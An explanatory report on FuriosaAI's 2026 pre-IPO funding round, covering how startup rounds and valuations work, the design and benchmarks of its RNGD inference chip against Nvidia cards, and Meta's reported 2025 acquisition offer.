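# FuriosaAI's pre-IPO funding round: the plan to raise up to $500 million and what came of it

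## Inference chips, funding rounds and stock listings: the background

FuriosaAI is a company in Seoul that designs chips for running AI models. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that it wanted to raise $300 million to $500 million before listing its shares, possibly as early as 2027. The round closed in October 2026 at $620 million and valued the company at about $2.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *FuriosaAI raises $620m at a $2.9bn valuation for its Nvidia rival chips*). By then the company had moved its target for the listing to the second half of 2028, according to the South Korean trade daily Electronic Times (박, 2026, *AI 반도체 유니콘… 상장 속도 늦춘다*).

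### Training and inference

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training finds these weights. A developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, measures how far off its predictions are and adjusts the weights a little each time, often for weeks or months on thousands of chips at once. During inference, which comes after training, the weights stay fixed and chips calculate the answer to a user's question one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training is a one-time cost for each model, whereas inference adds a small cost for every answer.

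The two jobs also make different demands on hardware. In training, chips have to store intermediate results to calculate the corrections, and they constantly exchange data with thousands of other chips. A company that designs chips only for inference, as FuriosaAI does, can leave out much of the hardware this requires and use the silicon and electricity to produce tokens cheaply.

Nvidia (2026), the American company whose graphics processing units (GPUs) run most of the world's AI, told shareholders in its annual report that inference had overtaken training as the dominant workload. Much of the growth comes from agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. A simple chatbot gives one reply to a question, whereas an agent makes a plan, calls a tool such as a search engine, reads the result, revises the plan and continues, sometimes for hours. At every step, the chips generate new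 tokens and process the text accumulated so far. Reasoning models add to the load because they generate lengthy intermediate working before the answer. Nvidia sells the hardware, so its account of booming demand is partly a sales pitch, but the mechanism is real and the company's sales figures are consistent with it.

In February 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that "without compute, there's no way to generate tokens," and that without tokens there is no way to grow revenue (Fortune, 2026). If he is right, a data center operator with a fixed supply of electricity earns more by getting more tokens out of each watt. FuriosaAI competes mainly on this measure, performance per watt. So does Nvidia, which cites a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which its GB300 system delivered up to 50 times the output per megawatt of Hopper, an earlier generation. The largest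 gains came on tasks that need very fast responses. By the time a startup's chip reaches volume production, customers may be comparing it with a newer generation of GPUs than the one it was shown to beat.

### From a design to a card in a server

An accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models, mostly multiplying large arrays of numbers, faster or with less energy than a general processor. Korean sources often call it an NPU, or neural processing unit. Customers usually buy it on a card, a circuit board that holds the chip, its memory and its power circuits and plugs into a server. The server's ordinary processor passes work to the card and collects the results. FuriosaAI's current product, RNGD (pronounced "renegade"), is such a card. Dina reports that it draws 180 watts and needs only air cooling. Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell platform, by contrast, joins 72 GPUs in a single liquid-cooled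 system.

FuriosaAI and Nvidia are both "fabless", meaning they own no chip factories, or fabs. The *Business* section of Nvidia's annual filing with US regulators shows how a fabless company divides up the work. Nvidia's engineers design the chips. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, then prints them onto wafers, silicon discs that each hold many chips. Nvidia uses Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung as foundries, and buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Packaging joins the processor and memory in one unit, and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble and test the finished products. Server makers build the cards into complete machines, which cloud companies and other businesses install in data centers.

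TSMC also makes FuriosaAI's chips, so the startup competes with the industry's largest buyer for manufacturing capacity. It has to compete for memory as well. Accelerators for large models typically use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, because the chip has to reread the model's weights for each step of an answer, and slow memory would leave it idle. Memory of all kinds was scarce in 2026, and Micron expects the shortage to tighten into 2028.

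### Nvidia's lead in chips and software

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centers. FuriosaAI's revenue for all of 2025 was 5.7 billion won, or roughly $4 million, by 박's figures.

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, so about 75 cents of each dollar of sales remained after the cost of producing the goods. This margin attracts rivals, since a competitor with similar costs could charge much less and still make money on every card. Nvidia could also cut its own prices substantially if a competitor threatened its sales.

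Nvidia's lead comes from its software as well as its chips. In 2006 it introduced CUDA, a programming platform that opened its GPUs, until then used mainly for video games, to other kinds of calculation. Outside programmers have been building on it since, and Nvidia counts more than 7.5 million developers who use CUDA and its other tools. More than half of Nvidia's own engineers work on software. The company describes the confidence that CUDA gives its customers as "one of the deepest moats we have created." Code written for CUDA does not run unmodified on another company's chip, so a rival has to supply its own compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chip, along with libraries of ready-made routines, and then persuade a customer's engineers to learn them.

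Nvidia is probably less protected from competitors in inference than in training. Researchers who invent new training methods want tools flexible enough to handle their next idea, while a company that runs one finished model mostly wants that model to run well. But models change every few months, and a new design can mean more software work for every chip company that wants to support it. Nvidia also paid to license technology from Groq, a startup that designed inference chips, and built it into Vera Rubin, its newest platform. The competitors Nvidia names include AMD, Huawei, Intel and cloud companies that design chips for their own use, such as Alphabet and Amazon, but no inference startups.

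### Why the money has to come before the sales

A chip designer spends for years before it has anything to sell. It pays engineers, licenses design software and ready-made circuit blocks, and pays the foundry for masks, the stencils that carry a chip's pattern. A mistake found after the first wafers return can mean new masks and months of delay. Customers then test samples before ordering in quantity. An unnamed finance-industry source told 박 that AI chips take a long time to go from development through customer testing to mass production and revenue. FuriosaAI was founded in 2017, and RNGD went into mass production in January 2026. By its own count, the company had already raised $246 million by the middle of 2025.

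Production then brings a larger bill, which comes early because suppliers want commitments well ahead of delivery, while the chip company's customers generally pay once the cards arrive. Nvidia has at times waited more than 12 months for supplies. To secure them, it has paid premiums and deposits, signed prepaid capacity agreements and placed orders it cannot cancel. Its supply-related commitments stood at $50.3 billion before rising further in the quarter that Fortune covered in February 2026. Nvidia can pay for these from its operations, which generated $103 billion in cash in its 2026 fiscal year. A startup with a few million dollars in sales has to pay with investors' money, and it may well get worse terms because suppliers have less reason to trust its forecasts.

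Ordering ahead also carries the risk that demand will fall. In April 2025 the US government began to require a license to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Demand for the chip fell, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase obligations. Nvidia could absorb the loss, but a company with one main product and a year's supply of it on order might not survive a proportionate one.

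### Lettered rounds and valuations

A private company usually raises this kind of money in a funding round, in which it creates new shares and sells them to a limited group of investors, such as venture capital funds, banks, other companies and sometimes the state. Startups typically begin with a seed round and go on to Series A, B and C, as The Asia Business Daily explained when FuriosaAI raised money in 2025. Series D comes next. The letters are a convention, but investors expect more evidence of a working business at each stage. A company that needs cash between two lettered rounds may raise a bridge round, as FuriosaAI did in 2025 with its Series C bridge.

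To set the price of the new shares, the company and the investors have to agree on what the company is worth. The pre-money valuation is the agreed value before the new cash arrives, and the post-money valuation is that figure plus the cash. Suppose a company has 400 shares and a pre-money valuation of $400 million, so each share is worth $1 million. If it sells 100 new shares for $100 million, the post-money valuation is $500 million and the new investors own 100 of the 500 shares, or 20%. A founder who had 200 shares before the round still has them, but the founder's stake falls from 50% to 40%. This reduction is called dilution, and founders accept it in the hope that a smaller stake in a better-funded company will be worth more.

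News stories may report a company's valuation before new investment (pre-money) or after it (post-money). In the 2025 bridge round, FuriosaAI raised 170 billion won at a pre-money valuation of 830 billion won, according to WowTale (2025). Its post-money valuation was therefore 1 trillion won, the level at which the South Korean press began to call it a unicorn, and the new money bought about 17% of the company. The $2.9 billion valuation of October 2026 is also post-money, according to FuriosaAI's announcement in Design & Reuse's *FuriosaAI Secures $620 Million Series D*.

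Both kinds of valuation are based on a price that a small number of investors agree to pay for a fraction of the shares. They are not market prices, because nobody has tested whether the remaining shares would sell at that price. The investors also commonly receive preferred shares, which pay out before ordinary ones if the company fails or is sold cheaply, and this protection makes a high headline valuation easier to accept.

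### Pre-IPO rounds and the listing

An initial public offering (IPO) is the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange. The company can sell new shares to raise money for the business, and existing shareholders can sell some of theirs and keep the proceeds. Large early holders usually have to wait some months after the listing to sell the rest, but most still hope to cash out this way. Until a company lists, an investor who wants cash has to find a private buyer for the shares or hope that another company buys the whole business. Venture funds typically have about ten years before they must return money to their own backers. DSC Investment, a South Korean venture firm, first invested in FuriosaAI in 2017, so a listing in late 2028 would come eleven years later.

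A pre-IPO round is a private funding round that a company raises when it plans to list its shares. The money supports the business until the listing, and the price investors pay gives later buyers a benchmark. FuriosaAI's 2026 round was called both a pre-IPO round, which describes its purpose, and a Series D, which describes its place in the sequence of rounds. Neither name commits the company to a listing date. FuriosaAI's domestic rival Rebellions, which also designs inference chips, completed a pre-IPO round of 640 billion won ($419 million) in March 2026. The Investor reported that 250 billion won of it came from the National Growth Fund, a South Korean state fund for strategic industries, and 300 billion won from Mirae Asset Financial Group.

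Companies often hire investment banks to run rounds of this size. The bankers prepare financial projections and a presentation, suggest a price range, approach investors and help negotiate terms, usually for a fee that depends on the amount raised. They may also hope to manage the later IPO, which is a bigger job. FuriosaAI hired Morgan Stanley and Mirae Asset Securities to help close its round, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI chip developer FuriosaAI reportedly raising up to $500M* (2026). Mirae Asset Securities belongs to the group that invested 300 billion won in Rebellions, the other of South Korea's two best-known inference startups.

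An IPO price has to satisfy many more buyers than a private round does, and those buyers can compare it with published accounts. 박 attributes the recent caution of South Korean chip startups to this. Private investors have valued FuriosaAI, Rebellions and DeepX at up to 800 times their 2025 revenue, and a company that lists before its sales grow may have to accept less than its last private valuation. Rebellions, which is due to list first, plans to apply for the exchange's preliminary review by the end of 2026 and to join Kospi, the country's main stock market, in the first half of 2027. Wang (2026), in *Rebellions' IPO plan tests market appetite for inference chips*, treats that listing as a test of whether public investors will share private investors' enthusiasm for these chips. If both companies keep to their dates, FuriosaAI will be able to study more than a year of trading in Rebellions'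 shares before it prices its own.

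## 2017 to 2024: the first chip and the design of RNGD

June Paik and Kim Han-joon started FuriosaAI in 2017. Both were researchers at Samsung Electronics and had designed chips there and at AMD, according to KED Global's *AI chip venture set to challenge Nvidia, Intel, Google* (2019). About 20 engineers from Samsung, Qualcomm, AMD and the technical university KAIST left their jobs to join them in 2018. FuriosaAI (2024) lists three founding engineers, the third of whom had worked at Qualcomm. Paik, whose name also appears as Baek Jun-ho, is the chief executive and Kim the chief technology officer.

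South Korea's chip industry mostly made memory chips, and many people advised the founders to try something easier, such as chips for connected household devices. Paik thought AI chips suited a startup because a small team could decide quickly. He told KED Global that Intel might be impossible to displace in ordinary processors, but in data center and self-driving chips, "we're at the same starting point as Nvidia and Google." That was optimistic, because Google had been running inference on its own chips since 2015.

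Early on, the company wrote its main software in Rust, which was then an experimental programming language, and designed its circuits in Chisel instead of the standard Verilog, according to *Capsule Introduction*, a note from Seoul National University's computer science and engineering department for a lecture Paik gave at the university.

### Warboy, a chip for images

FuriosaAI's first chip, Warboy, recognizes objects in images and video. The company developed it on a budget of a few million dollars, and Samsung manufactured it on a 14-nanometer process, which was old and fairly cheap by 2021. Lower numbers mean newer processes, which pack transistors more densely and use less energy per operation. By FuriosaAI's specifications, Warboy performs up to 64 trillion 8-bit operations a second and draws 40 to 60 watts. It has 32 MB of SRAM, the small, fast memory on the chip itself, and reads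 its main memory at 66 GB a second.

In September 2021 the company entered Warboy in MLPerf, a benchmark in which chip makers run the same models under common rules and the industry group MLCommons reviews the results. Warboy was about 1.5 times as fast as Nvidia's T4 card at classifying images and detecting objects, and the T4 cost 2.5 to 3 times as much, according to KED Global's *Korean startup FuriosaAI's Warboy overtakes Nvidia* (2021). The T4 was three years old and already on sale, whereas FuriosaAI had submitted Warboy in the "Preview" category, for hardware not yet on sale. Six months later the company had raised Warboy's performance on the benchmark by 113% through compiler improvements alone, according to FuriosaAI (2024).

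Warboy didn't become a large business. Kakao, a South Korean internet company, deployed it on a small scale. FuriosaAI had planned to sell it from the first half of 2022, but the chip reached mass production only shortly before June 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *See You in 10 Months* (2023).

### The larger bet

FuriosaAI got the idea for its second chip from GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. *RNGD* (Paik, 2024), a talk at the Hot Chips conference, dates the idea to 2021 and the start of development to 2022. So the company chose to build for language models before ChatGPT made them famous.

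In 2021 Paik planned to spend more than 100 billion won (about $85 million) on the next generation of chips, when FuriosaAI had raised only 80 billion won in its whole history. Running a model like GPT-3 also required much faster external memory than Warboy had. ResNet-50, the image classifier in the MLPerf test, has about 25 million weights, which all fit in Warboy's SRAM at 8 bits each. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so a chip running it has to keep fetching them from memory outside the processor.

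FuriosaAI therefore moved from Samsung's foundry to TSMC's 5-nanometer process and put two stacks of HBM3 beside the processor. SK Hynix supplies them, Paik said in TechRadar's *The AI data centers of 2036 won't be filled with GPUs*. The first samples arrived in May 2024, about a year after the company had hoped to unveil the chip, and ran a language model by July.

The table compares RNGD with Warboy and the two Nvidia cards that FuriosaAI used as its first baselines. Most of the figures for RNGD and the Nvidia cards come from *TCP* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024), the paper in which FuriosaAI's engineers described the chip's design.

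| | Warboy | RNGD | Nvidia L40S | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Samsung 14 nm | TSMC 5 nm | TSMC 5 nm | TSMC 4 nm |
| Memory | 16 GB | 48 GB | 48 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 0.066 | 1.5 | 0.86 | 3.35 |
| 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 64 | 512 | 733 | 1,979 |
| Rated power (watts) | 40–60 | 150, later 180 | 350 | 700 |

RNGD also has 256 MB of SRAM, which it can read at 384 TB a second, 256 times as fast as its HBM. The chip has 40 billion transistors and runs at 1 GHz.

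FuriosaAI rated RNGD at 150 watts at launch in August 2024, according to a copy of the announcement in Nomad76 (2024), *FuriosaAI Unveils RNGD Power-Efficient AI Processor at Hot Chips 2024*. The version on the company's own site now has 180 watts. FuriosaAI's engineers later measured 181 watts for a whole card running Llama 3.1 8B, of which the chip used 159. The higher rating is therefore the realistic one for a customer, and it matters for the comparisons below.

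### What memory bandwidth allows

A chip's arithmetic speed, data transfer speed and memory capacity limit how fast it can run a model. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* uses these limits to estimate the time a calculation must take, and the same method works for RNGD.

A model with 32 billion parameters, or weights, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each fills 32 GB of the card's 48 GB. To produce one token, the chip has to use every weight once, and since the SRAM holds less than 1% of them, it has to read nearly all of them from HBM. At 1,500 GB a second, it can read the whole model about 47 times a second (1,500 ÷ 32), so a single user gets at most about 47 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic.

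At 47 tokens a second, the chip's arithmetic units are mostly idle. Each token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 64 billion operations in total, so the chip performs about 3 trillion operations a second out of the 512 trillion available.

Batching uses the idle arithmetic capacity. If eight users are waiting for their next token, the chip can read each weight once and apply it to all eight, which gives up to 375 tokens a second in total at the same speed per user. This works until the calculations take as long as the reading. One pass through the weights takes about 21 milliseconds. In that time the chip can perform 10.9 trillion operations, enough for about 170 tokens. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, and adding users only makes everyone wait longer.

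In practice the chip runs out of memory first. The model also stores intermediate results, known as the KV cache, for every token in each user's conversation. Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open model of this size, needs about 0.13 MB per token if it stores them at 8 bits. A conversation of 4,096 tokens then takes about 0.54 GB, so the 16 GB left on the card holds about 30 conversations. The chip has to read these results too, so each pass reads 48 GB and the card makes 31 passes a second. Thirty users would get a total of about 940 tokens a second, 20 times what one user gets alone, but each user's speed would fall from about 47 tokens a second to 31.

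These are upper limits, and real systems fall well below them. When LG tested its 32-billion-parameter model on a server with four RNGD cards, a single user got 60 tokens a second, according to GamesBeat's *LG AI Research taps FuriosaAI to get 2.25X better LLM inference performance*. The bandwidth of four cards would allow 188 tokens a second at 8 bits.

### Attention as a tensor contraction

FuriosaAI's main technical claim is that RNGD uses tensor contraction as its basic operation. Most AI accelerators instead multiply matrices of a fixed size. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. To contract two tensors, a chip multiplies their entries and sums over a dimension they share. Matrix multiplication is the familiar two-dimensional case: C[m,n] = Σₖ A[m,k] B[k,n].

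Attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones, has more dimensions. For every token the model calculates a query, a list of numbers that represents what the token needs from the rest of the text, and a key, which represents what the token offers to others. It then scores each query against each key:

S[b,h,q,k] = Σ_d Q[b,h,q,d] K[b,h,k,d]

Here b is the user's request within the batch, and h is the head, one of several attention calculations that run in parallel. The indices q and k are the positions of the two tokens in the text, and d indexes the entries of the query and the key, which often have 128 each. Summing over d leaves the other four dimensions in the result.

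A chip built for matrix multiplication can calculate the same scores by handling each combination of b and h as a separate matrix product and cutting each product into tiles that fit its multiplier. The cutting can waste hardware or energy.

Some of the waste comes from padding. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* describes Google's TPU as essentially a core for multiplying matrices attached to fast memory. The multiplier is a systolic array, a grid of small units that each pass data to the next in a fixed rhythm. The grid is 256 by 256 in the two newest versions and 128 by 128 in earlier ones, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU performance guide*. When a tensor is too small for the grid, the compiler fills the gap with zeros, which take up both multipliers and memory. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* calculates that attention can use at most 50% of a 256-wide array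 in Llama 3 8B, whose heads have 128 entries, and only 25% in OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose heads have 64.

GPUs largely avoid this problem because their matrix units work on small tiles. According to SemiAnalysis, heads of 64 or 128 entries run close to peak speed on Nvidia's H100 and B200. The drawback of small tiles is that the chip has to fetch each number more often. When it multiplies two square tiles with sides of length t, it uses each number in only t multiplications, and fetching a number often uses more energy than multiplying it.

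GPU programmers have found ways around this too. FlashAttention, a widely used GPU routine, processes attention in blocks and keeps the intermediate scores on the chip. FuriosaAI's description of GPUs as machines that break everything into fixed matrix products is fair for the circuits, but it leaves out how much efficiency good software recovers. In a post on attention, the company conceded that efficiency gains "aren't inherent in tensor contraction" and come only with hardware designed for it.

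### How the chip works, step by step

FuriosaAI calls its design the Tensor Contraction Processor, or TCP. An RNGD chip has eight processing elements, which can work separately or in groups of up to four. Each element contains an ordinary processor core that issues commands, an engine that moves tensors in and out of HBM, and a tensor unit that does the heavy arithmetic. The tensor unit has 64 slices and a spare in case a manufacturing defect ruins one.

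A slice is a small pipeline with its own share of the SRAM, about half a megabyte. Its fetch unit reads numbers from the SRAM in a set order, its operation unit calculates with them, and its commit unit writes the results back in whatever layout the next step needs. The operation unit has eight dot-product engines, each of which multiplies 64 pairs of 8-bit numbers per clock cycle and adds up the results. For 512 slices at 1 GHz, this works out to about 524 trillion operations a second, which FuriosaAI lists as 512 trillion.

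The fetch network joins the slices. It can send what one slice reads to many others along routes that stay fixed for the length of an operation, so no traffic jams occur. Kim and colleagues illustrate it with a text of 256 tokens and four attention heads, each with 128 entries:

1. The compiler gives each head 16 of the 64 slices. Every slice stores 16 of the head's 256 queries in its SRAM and 16 of its 256 keys in its registers, which are smaller and closer to the multipliers.
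2. A slice reads one query from its SRAM and sends it to all eight dot-product engines, which compare it with eight keys at once.
3. A buffer supplies the same query again for the other eight keys. The slice has now used the query 16 times after reading it once.
4. The fetch network passes the query to the next slice, which compares it with its own 16 keys, and so on through all 16 slices.

The chip uses the query 16 × 16 = 256 times in total for a single read from SRAM. The scores are spread across the slices, so each slice finds its own largest score, and the slices exchange these to find the overall maximum. A separate vector engine then turns the scores into the weights the model uses to mix information from other tokens.

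For another operation, the compiler can wire the same slices differently. Four slices can all take the same input and apply it to four sets of weights, which suits large batches, or they can work in pairs, with each pair handling an input twice as wide. A systolic array can't be rearranged this way. Paik argued that this flexibility matters more in inference, where the number of users changes from moment to moment, than in training, where batches are large and steady.

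TCP still needs padding in some cases. One of the inner dimensions of LLaMA-2 7B is not a power of two, and Kim and colleagues report that they had to pad it, which reduced performance. With texts longer than about 2,000 tokens, the attention scores no longer fit in the SRAM, and the extra traffic to HBM slightly lowers the utilization of the multipliers.

### A schedule fixed in advance

All this depends on the compiler, which decides in advance where each tensor lies in memory, which slice reads it and when, and in what order the chip processes the dimensions. Kim and colleagues call such an order a "tactic". On a GPU, by contrast, the hardware assigns work to its cores as they become free. RNGD executes the compiler's plan with predictable timing, so the compiler can estimate the speed and power use of many tactics and compare them without running them.

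It also has to account for how operations affect one another. If one layer of the model leaves its output in a layout that the next layer can't use, the chip must rearrange the data, which may be less efficient than using a slightly slower tactic with a matching layout. While the tensor unit works on one step, the transfer engine loads the tensors for the next from HBM, and the processor core keeps a queue of commands filled so that neither has to wait. Some values, such as the number of users or the length of a reply, can't be known in advance, so the core updates the tensor dimensions in the chip's control registers as it runs.

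*FuriosaAI RNGD* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same team, describes this division of labor as a way to keep the hardware simple. The complexity moves into software that FuriosaAI has to write and maintain with a tiny fraction of Nvidia's staff. In *The tensor contraction bet*, an interview with Paik, Harold describes an engineering team weighted heavily toward software.

Customers mostly don't see any of this. They start with a model in PyTorch, the standard programming framework for AI. PyTorch extracts the model's calculations as a graph, and FuriosaAI's quantizer reduces the weights to 8 or 4 bits if the customer wants that. A parallelizer splits large models over several cards before the compiler produces the program for the chip. Furiosa-LLM replaces vLLM, the open-source program that many companies use to serve language models on GPUs. It adds new user requests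 to the running batch as others finish, and uses PagedAttention, a method vLLM introduced, to store each conversation's KV cache in small blocks so little memory is wasted.

When the compiler handles a new operation badly, programmers can write tactics by hand. Kim and colleagues note that academic researchers have regularly beaten GPU makers' own software this way, but FuriosaAI has far fewer outside developers who might try than Nvidia does. In December 2024, while customers were still testing sample cards, FuriosaAI (2024) announced a release of its development kit and results for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models.

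### The first measurements

FuriosaAI's early comparisons with Nvidia look less impressive as power measurements improve. The table lists the four main comparisons. Kim and colleagues ran LLaMA-2 7B with 2,048 input and 2,048 output tokens per user, and used Nvidia's published results for comparison. Choi and colleagues ran GPT-J 6B, an older language model, in the MLPerf scenario.

| Model and baseline | RNGD | Nvidia card | Power, RNGD / Nvidia (watts) | RNGD's advantage per watt |
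|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, 16 users, L40S | 935 tokens/s | 531 tokens/s | 150 / 350, both rated | 4.1 times |
| LLaMA-2 7B, 32 users, H100 | 1,293 tokens/s | 2,230 tokens/s | 150 / 700, both rated | 2.7 times |
| GPT-J 6B, L40S | 12.0 queries/s | 12.3 queries/s | 185 / 320, both measured | 1.69 times |
| GPT-J 6B, H100 | 12.0 queries/s | 31.1 queries/s | 185 measured / 700 assumed | 1.46 times |

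For LLaMA-2, Kim and colleagues divided each card's output by its rated power, because they found it hard to measure the power the GPUs drew. RNGD was later rated at 180 watts, which lowers its advantage over the H100 in output per watt from 2.7 times to about 2.2 times. The test also limited both cards to 32 users. At the length of the test's conversations, 32 of them fill most of RNGD's memory, but the H100 has 80 GB and could serve about twice as many at once, which would raise its output per watt.

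The GPT-J results are based on better data, at least for the L40S, because FuriosaAI measured both that card and RNGD. The H100's 700 watts are still an assumption. The L40S drew 91% of its rated power in the same test, and if the H100 did too, RNGD's lead over it would shrink from 46% to about 34%. If the H100 drew 480 watts, RNGD would have no lead. MLCommons didn't verify the RNGD figures either.

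RNGD had been running for only a few months, however, and its software was improving. Between the Hot Chips talk and the later paper, the GPT-J result rose from 11.5 to 12.0 queries a second at the same power. Llama 3.1 8B, which the team had only begun to optimize, ran at 3,265 tokens a second on 181 watts, or 18 tokens per joule. By FuriosaAI's own account, software improvements alone also made Nvidia's H100 2.4 times as fast in the six months after its first MLPerf results.

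FuriosaAI's *Benchmarking RNGD on Backend.AI* (2026) summarizes a later comparison that the company published with Lablup, a South Korean maker of software for managing AI servers. Four RNGD cards ran Qwen3-32B against four of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation RTX PRO 6000 cards. The RNGD cards delivered 1.3 to 1.5 times as many tokens per watt, and with 256 simultaneous requests they reached 95% of the Nvidia cards' output. RNGD therefore kept its efficiency advantage against a newer generation of GPU, although the RTX PRO 6000 uses graphics memory and is not the Blackwell product that large data centers buy for their biggest models.

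### Does the design save the energy?

Choi and colleagues attribute RNGD's efficiency to its native support for tensor contractions. A newer manufacturing process can't be the reason, because the L40S comes from the same 5-nanometer generation as RNGD and the H100 comes from a slightly newer one.

Memory explains more of RNGD's advantage. Generating tokens mostly means reading weights and KV caches, so throughput per watt should depend largely on bandwidth per watt. On the original ratings, RNGD has 4.1 times the bandwidth per watt of the L40S, exactly its advantage in the LLaMA-2 test. RNGD uses HBM and the L40S uses cheaper graphics memory, and that difference alone could account for the whole gap. Kim and colleagues also attribute RNGD's throughput per watt to its high memory bandwidth relative to its power. Against the H100, which also uses HBM, RNGD has 2.1 times the bandwidth per watt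 and a measured advantage of 2.7 times. That leaves a factor of about 1.3 to be explained by the design, the software and the choice of 32 users.

Clock speed is harder to rule out as an explanation for RNGD's efficiency. RNGD runs at 1 GHz, while the H100 can reach about 2 GHz and the L40S about 2.5 GHz. Higher clock speeds need higher voltages, and the energy of each operation grows roughly with the square of the voltage, so any large chip running slowly will look efficient next to a fast one. Neither paper checks this by repeating the test with the GPU's clock speed or power limited, which usually reduces a GPU's speed less than its power use.

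Better evidence for the design comes from the first stage of inference, when the chip reads the user's whole prompt at once. With a long prompt, arithmetic limits the speed of this stage more than memory does. RNGD took 65 milliseconds to process 2,048 tokens with LLaMA-2 7B. The L40S took 73, despite a peak speed 43% higher than RNGD's, and the H100 took 36 with nearly four times the peak. Relative to peak speed, RNGD did about 1.6 times as much work as the L40S and 2.1 times as much as the H100, as one would expect if the slices and the compiler keep the multipliers busy. Nvidia's peak figures assume clock speeds that its cards may not hold under full load, so scheduling may not explain the whole gap.

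Kim and colleagues also compared tactics for one attention layer on their own chip. Some took as long as others but used noticeably more power, mainly because they left dot-product engines idle. The power figures are estimates from design software, but the comparison isolates the effect of scheduling because the manufacturing process, clock speed and memory were the same throughout. It doesn't show how well a GPU with good software would do on the same layer.

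The design probably saves energy, but less than the headline ratios suggest. Most of its advantage over the L40S seems to come from pairing a modest processor with expensive memory. That was a sound engineering decision, but a competitor could do the same without adopting tensor contractions.

### RNGD among other accelerators

*Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025), a review from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, covers about a hundred commercial AI chips, cards and systems. It classes RNGD as a tensor accelerator, alongside Google's TPUs, Groq's chip and Rebellions' ATOM Max. The survey sorts chips by how they organize and schedule work, and the grouping is reasonable on that basis. FuriosaAI might still object to it, because the company presents its design as a break with fixed matrix units like the TPU's.

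The survey rates tensor accelerators "high" for operations per watt and GPUs "medium", but GPUs are more flexible. Changing the model on a tensor accelerator takes minutes, where a GPU may need seconds, because the operator has to load new weights and code and the compiler has to map the model onto the hardware again. The delay hardly matters to a company that runs one model all day, but it matters more to a cloud provider whose customers bring a new model every week.

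The survey plots each product's peak speed against its peak power, using manufacturers' published figures. RNGD's peak speed per watt is barely higher than the H100's. Both chips offer about 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations a second per watt, RNGD at 180 watts and the H100 at 700. Any efficiency advantage for RNGD would have to come from using more of its peak speed in real work, which the survey doesn't test.

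Reuther and colleagues cite Groq's chip as a case where design mattered more than the manufacturing process. It is made on an old 12-nanometer process but often outperforms accelerators with much smaller transistors. They name AMD, Groq and Cerebras as significant competitors to Nvidia and say that many other products are gaining footholds. They also dropped several companies from the list that year, including Untether AI and Esperanto, which had working AI chips but were shutting down.

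## 2025: LG's test, Meta's offer and a $735 million valuation

FuriosaAI began 2025 with a working chip and almost no sales. In 2024, its revenue fell 18.3% to $2.3 million and it lost $109 million, according to Asia Business Outlook's *FuriosaAI raises $125M amid South Korea's chip push*. That loss is nearly as much as the company had raised since 2017, so part of it was probably an accounting charge. DIGITIMES reported in December 2024 that the Saudi oil company Aramco and LG AI Research, the AI laboratory of the South Korean conglomerate LG, were testing sample cards.

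### Meta's offer

According to TechRadar's *South Korea's hottest AI hardware startup reportedly said no to $800m acquisition*, an unnamed insider told the South Korean newspaper Maeil Business that Meta wanted to depend less on Nvidia. The insider said Meta had looked at AI chip companies in the US and Israel since October 2024, then settled on FuriosaAI and opened talks at the beginning of 2025. The first reports of Meta's interest appeared in February, and neither company responded to them, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta's $800m offer turned down by AI chip startup FuriosaAI*. On March 24, several outlets reported that FuriosaAI had refused an offer of $800 million, or about 1.2 trillion won.

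FuriosaAI has confirmed little of this. Bloomberg's story relied on one person who asked not to be named, and FuriosaAI declined to comment, according to the excerpt in OODA Loop's *AI Chip Startup FuriosaAI Rejects Meta’s $800 Million Offer*. Industry sources said Paik had told both his employees and Meta that the talks were over, according to The Korea Times' *FuriosaAI rejects Meta's $800 mil. takeover offer* (2025). Paik spoke on the record in July, when a reporter asked him why the deal had fallen through. "We want to continue our mission," he said in TechCrunch's *Instead of selling to Meta, AI chip startup FuriosaAI signed a huge customer*, and he talked about making AI computing more sustainable. He didn't deny that there had been an offer, so it's fairly safe to assume there was one, but the reported price comes only from unnamed sources.

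Bloomberg's source blamed FuriosaAI's refusal on differences over business direction and organization, not price, according to Verdict's *FuriosaAI rejects Meta offer*. Maeil's source said that people inside FuriosaAI had argued about the price but that Paik objected to other terms, according to Capital Brief's *FuriosaAI turns down US$800m bid from Meta*. The two accounts are compatible. Such objections are plausible, because a buyer that wanted chips for its own data centers might well have stopped FuriosaAI from selling to anyone else. But FuriosaAI was about to ask investors for money, so it also had a reason to let it be known that price wasn't the problem.

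FuriosaAI had good reasons to sell. Meta's offer was about 350 times FuriosaAI's 2024 revenue and, according to Maeil, about 400 billion won above the company's estimated market value. RNGD had no large customer, and Nvidia's lead in software made it uncertain that the chip would find one. Meta could have been that customer and paid to develop the next chip. A sale would also have repaid FuriosaAI's early investors after eight years, without a stock listing.

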